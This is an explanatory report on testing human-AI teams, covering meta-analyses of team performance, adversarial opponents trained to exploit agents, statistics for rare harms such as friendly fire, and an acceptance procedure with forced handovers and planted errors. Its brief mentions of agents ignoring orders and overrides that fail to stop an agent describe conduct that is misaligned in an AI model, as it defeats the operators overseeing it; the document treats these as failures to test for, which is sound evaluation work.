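*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, human-AI combinations performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever performed better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

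The average covers large differences between tasks and between partners.

| Experiments | Average g against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Decisions, such as choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | 0.19 (not reliably above zero) |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 |

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, a team gain of −4 points. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, a gain of 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed.

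*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the same researchers' update for generative AI, in which AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced this average loss to −0.20. Only 171 of the results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of these experiments could not have revealed a negative team gain.

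Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few for a firm conclusion. The update found a clearer association, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and objected that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Average g was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, although neither figure was reliably different from zero.

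Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI gave explanations. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, and with both it was 0.3, again with a wide margin of error. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them may be responsible. Still, the objection is a good reason to let operators practise before a trial and to report their early and late results separately, though it does not justify using a team that nobody has tested after practice.

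### How far these results apply to contests

Most of the experiments in these analyses involved tasks like classifying images, predicting prices or writing, in which nobody was trying to make the team fail. Few of them involved anything like a large team. In a separate review, Hughes and Habli counted 58 team designs, of which 34 had one person and one AI, and none had several people and several AIs.

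The meta-analyses are therefore good evidence against assuming that a team will outperform its better member, but they cannot be used to predict the team gain in a particular contest. Which member is better can depend on the opponent. KataGo, for example, is far better than amateurs against ordinary opponents but worse than amateurs against the ring adversary. If the pattern in the 2024 analysis carries over, the gain from pairing KataGo with an amateur would tend to be negative against ordinary opponents and positive against the ring adversary.

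The table shows why testers should calculate the gain for each opponent as well as overall. The figures are invented.

| Opponent | People alone | Agents alone | Team | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 80% of matches | 50% | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| Trained to exploit the agents, 20% of matches | 50% | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| All matches | 50% | 73% | 78% | +5 |

The team has the best overall record, although against each opponent either people alone or agents alone do at least as well. Someone who knew which opponent was coming could therefore choose people or agents to suit, but without that knowledge the team is the better choice, at least while opponents appear in these proportions.

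### People against an attacker that learns

In the attack-graph game that Aref and colleagues studied, participants defend data against an attacker that learns as it plays. Those who saw forecasts of the attacker's moves protected an average of 0.6 percentage points more of the data than those who did not (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.9).

Scores in this game are crowded near the top because the attacker can compromise at most one node per round, which sets a floor:

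lowest possible score = 1 − (data at the largest node ÷ all data)

If the six nodes held 10, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 units, the lowest possible score would be 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. Testers could rescale scores so that 0.75 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. The two groups' averages, 0.859 and 0.853, would then become 0.436 and 0.412. The difference would be four times as large, but so would the variation between participants, so rescaling would make the score easier to read without making the result more reliable.

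The two groups may also have differed before they started. Aref and colleagues posted the two versions of the game as separate tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, so each worker's group depended on which task they accepted. If one listing attracted more careful workers, their care would look like an effect of the forecasts. Using a single listing and randomly assigning each worker to a version would have avoided the problem.

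With 40 people per group, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was 0.63 standard deviations or more. Judging by the reported effect size, that is about 0.017 on the original scale, nearly three times the observed difference. The researchers estimate that detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from the forecasts, but a small benefit is still possible.

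The automated defenders led in rounds 11 to 20, but in the last ten rounds people with forecasts did best, followed by people without them. The gaps were small and the automated averages came from 40 simulated runs, so these results cannot establish that people are better against a practised attacker.

People with forecasts finished in 378 seconds on average, compared with 460 for those without. They may have used the forecasts to focus on the likeliest targets, or they may have followed the numbers without thinking. Aref and colleagues suggest showing an occasional wrong forecast to find out which. This would be particularly useful for safety because an adversary might deliberately supply wrong forecasts.

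### How many matches a trial needs

In the *Honor of Kings* trial, a skilled player's team won 42% of its matches with agents that ignored orders and 54% with agents that selected among them. The number of matches needed to detect such a difference depends on the two win rates, p₁ and p₂:

matches per condition = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For these win rates, the calculation is

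7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.2484) ÷ 0.0144 ≈ 268

so a trial needs roughly 270 matches per condition. With about 100, as in the *Honor of Kings* trial, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size is only about 40%.

The formula assumes that matches are independent, but one person's matches tend to resemble one another. If each player plays m matches in a condition, the required total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between results from the same player. With 18 matches each and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 17 × 0.05 = 1.85, so the trial needs about 500 matches per condition, or 28 players. Having the same players try every condition can reduce this number, because differences in skill partly cancel out.

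Harm is harder to measure because it is rarer. Suppose a team plays 300 matches without a single friendly-fire event, meaning that no one on the team hits a teammate. If the true rate were 1% of matches, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A perfect record in 300 matches therefore still allows a rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. A team with that rate would have an 87% chance of at least one event in its next 200 matches. A quick way to find the limit after a clean record is to divide 3 by the number of matches, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 matches.

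Few organisations can run 3,000 matches with people, but testers can stage the dangerous moments more often. If a teammate normally crosses the line of fire in one match out of 20, testers can stage a crossing in every match. After 300 staged crossings without a hit, the upper limit on the risk of a hit is about 1% per crossing, or one in 2,000 matches (0.01 ÷ 20 = 0.0005). This works only if the staged crossings resemble real ones and an opponent cannot make real crossings more common.

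None of these limits applies to a new kind of opponent. If all 300 matches were against opponents that only tried to win, a clean record is weak evidence that the team is safe against an opponent that tries to make it shoot its own members.

### Signs that a trial flatters the team

Some trials make a team look better than it is even when every number in the report is correct.

| Sign | How it flatters the team | What to add |
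|---|---|---|
| Opponents seen in training | The agents have practised against them | An opponent trained separately |
| Surrogate teammates only | Surrogates may not over-trust an agent, get distracted or misread a screen | Real operators |
| Novice operators | People alone are easy to beat, so almost any help looks valuable | Trained operators in every condition that includes people |
| No handovers under attack | The transfer of control costs little when nobody exploits it | Forced handovers while the opponent attacks |
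| One average for the whole trial | Good results in one stage hide failures in another | Results by stage and by opponent |

Testing novices can also make the team look worse, since they may struggle with its controls. The direction of the error is hard to guess, which is another reason to test the people who will do the job.

A trial that uses only easy tasks can also miss a human-AI team's weaknesses. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* (2025), all-human teams clearly outperformed human-AI teams overall, but the two did not differ significantly on easy tasks.

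A second attempt at failed tasks gives the team another unfair advantage. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared autonomous agents with human teams, many of whose members had an AI assistant, in a 24-hour capture-the-flag hacking contest. Contestants solved security puzzles and did not attack one another. The best agent solved 12 of 17 new puzzles and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place. Its developers then returned to the five it had failed, this time with a person helping, and solved two more. That raised the score to 5,700 points, which would have won the contest.

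Some of the 800-point gain may come from the second attempt rather than from human help, because the agent never got a second attempt alone and retrying failed puzzles can only raise a score. But the human help was real. On one puzzle, a person stopped the agent from repeatedly trying to run a program that needed a display, told it to examine the code instead, and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. A fair comparison would give the agent alone the same extra time and file.

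Reporting only the best of several tools is also misleading. If five tools each produce usable plans half the time, and testers check 30 plans from each, the best tool will seem to produce usable plans about 61% of the time through luck alone. The gap that Breaking Defense reported between people and the best tool in the Air Force's third DASH experiment is much too large to be explained by luck, but a new test of the winning tool would give a better estimate of its quality.

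The number of suggestions does not measure success either, even when machines generate 30 times as many as human teams, as they did in the second experiment reported in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025).

### An acceptance procedure

Someone other than the developers should run the final test, using a version of the team that the developers can no longer change.

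1. Set the limits before the first match. Write down the lowest acceptable win rate, the highest acceptable rate of each kind of harm, the longest acceptable handover and the number of matches.
2. Run people alone, agents alone and the team against ordinary opponents and at least one unseen opponent, trained to cause harm as well as to win.
3. Force handovers during attacks. Include some that come without warning, some while the operator is busy with another agent and some in which the opponent blocks the first command.
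4. Plant errors in the agents' advice and data. Count how many the operators catch and how many correct recommendations they reject.
5. Compare the limits with the worst rates that the results still allow. No friendly fire in 300 matches satisfies a limit of 1% but not one of 0.5%.
6. Approve the team only for the tasks, operators and conditions in the test, and state what will end the approval.

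Testers have to fix the number of matches in advance. If they accept any team that has no friendly-fire events in 300 matches, a team with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 7.5% if testers respond to a single event by adding 174 more matches and accept the team when those have no events. Testers who want to allow for one event should plan 474 matches from the start and accept the team if it has no more than one.

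A strict rule also rejects some good teams. A team with a true rate of one event in 1,000 matches would fail the 300-match test about a quarter of the time. When the harm is serious, rejecting a good team is usually better than accepting a dangerous one, because a fatal shot can't be undone. Developers of a rejected team can look for a cause and apply again with a new set of matches.

Approval need not require a positive team gain. If people reduce the agents' harm to within the limit, the team may be worth using even though it wins less often than the agents alone. If the team wins less often and causes as much harm as the agents alone, the people are not providing the protection that would justify including them, and the designers should reconsider how the team shares control.

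Approval should end automatically when the developers retrain an agent, when new sensors or operators fall outside the tested conditions, or when an opponent finds a way to cause failures on demand. The organisation should suspend use after one serious injury or one override that fails to stop an agent, until investigators find the cause. It could also withdraw the team if two missions in a block of 100 cause minor damage. A team that causes such damage in 0.1% of missions would trigger this rule in about 0.5% of blocks, while a team whose rate had risen to 5% would trigger it in about 96%.
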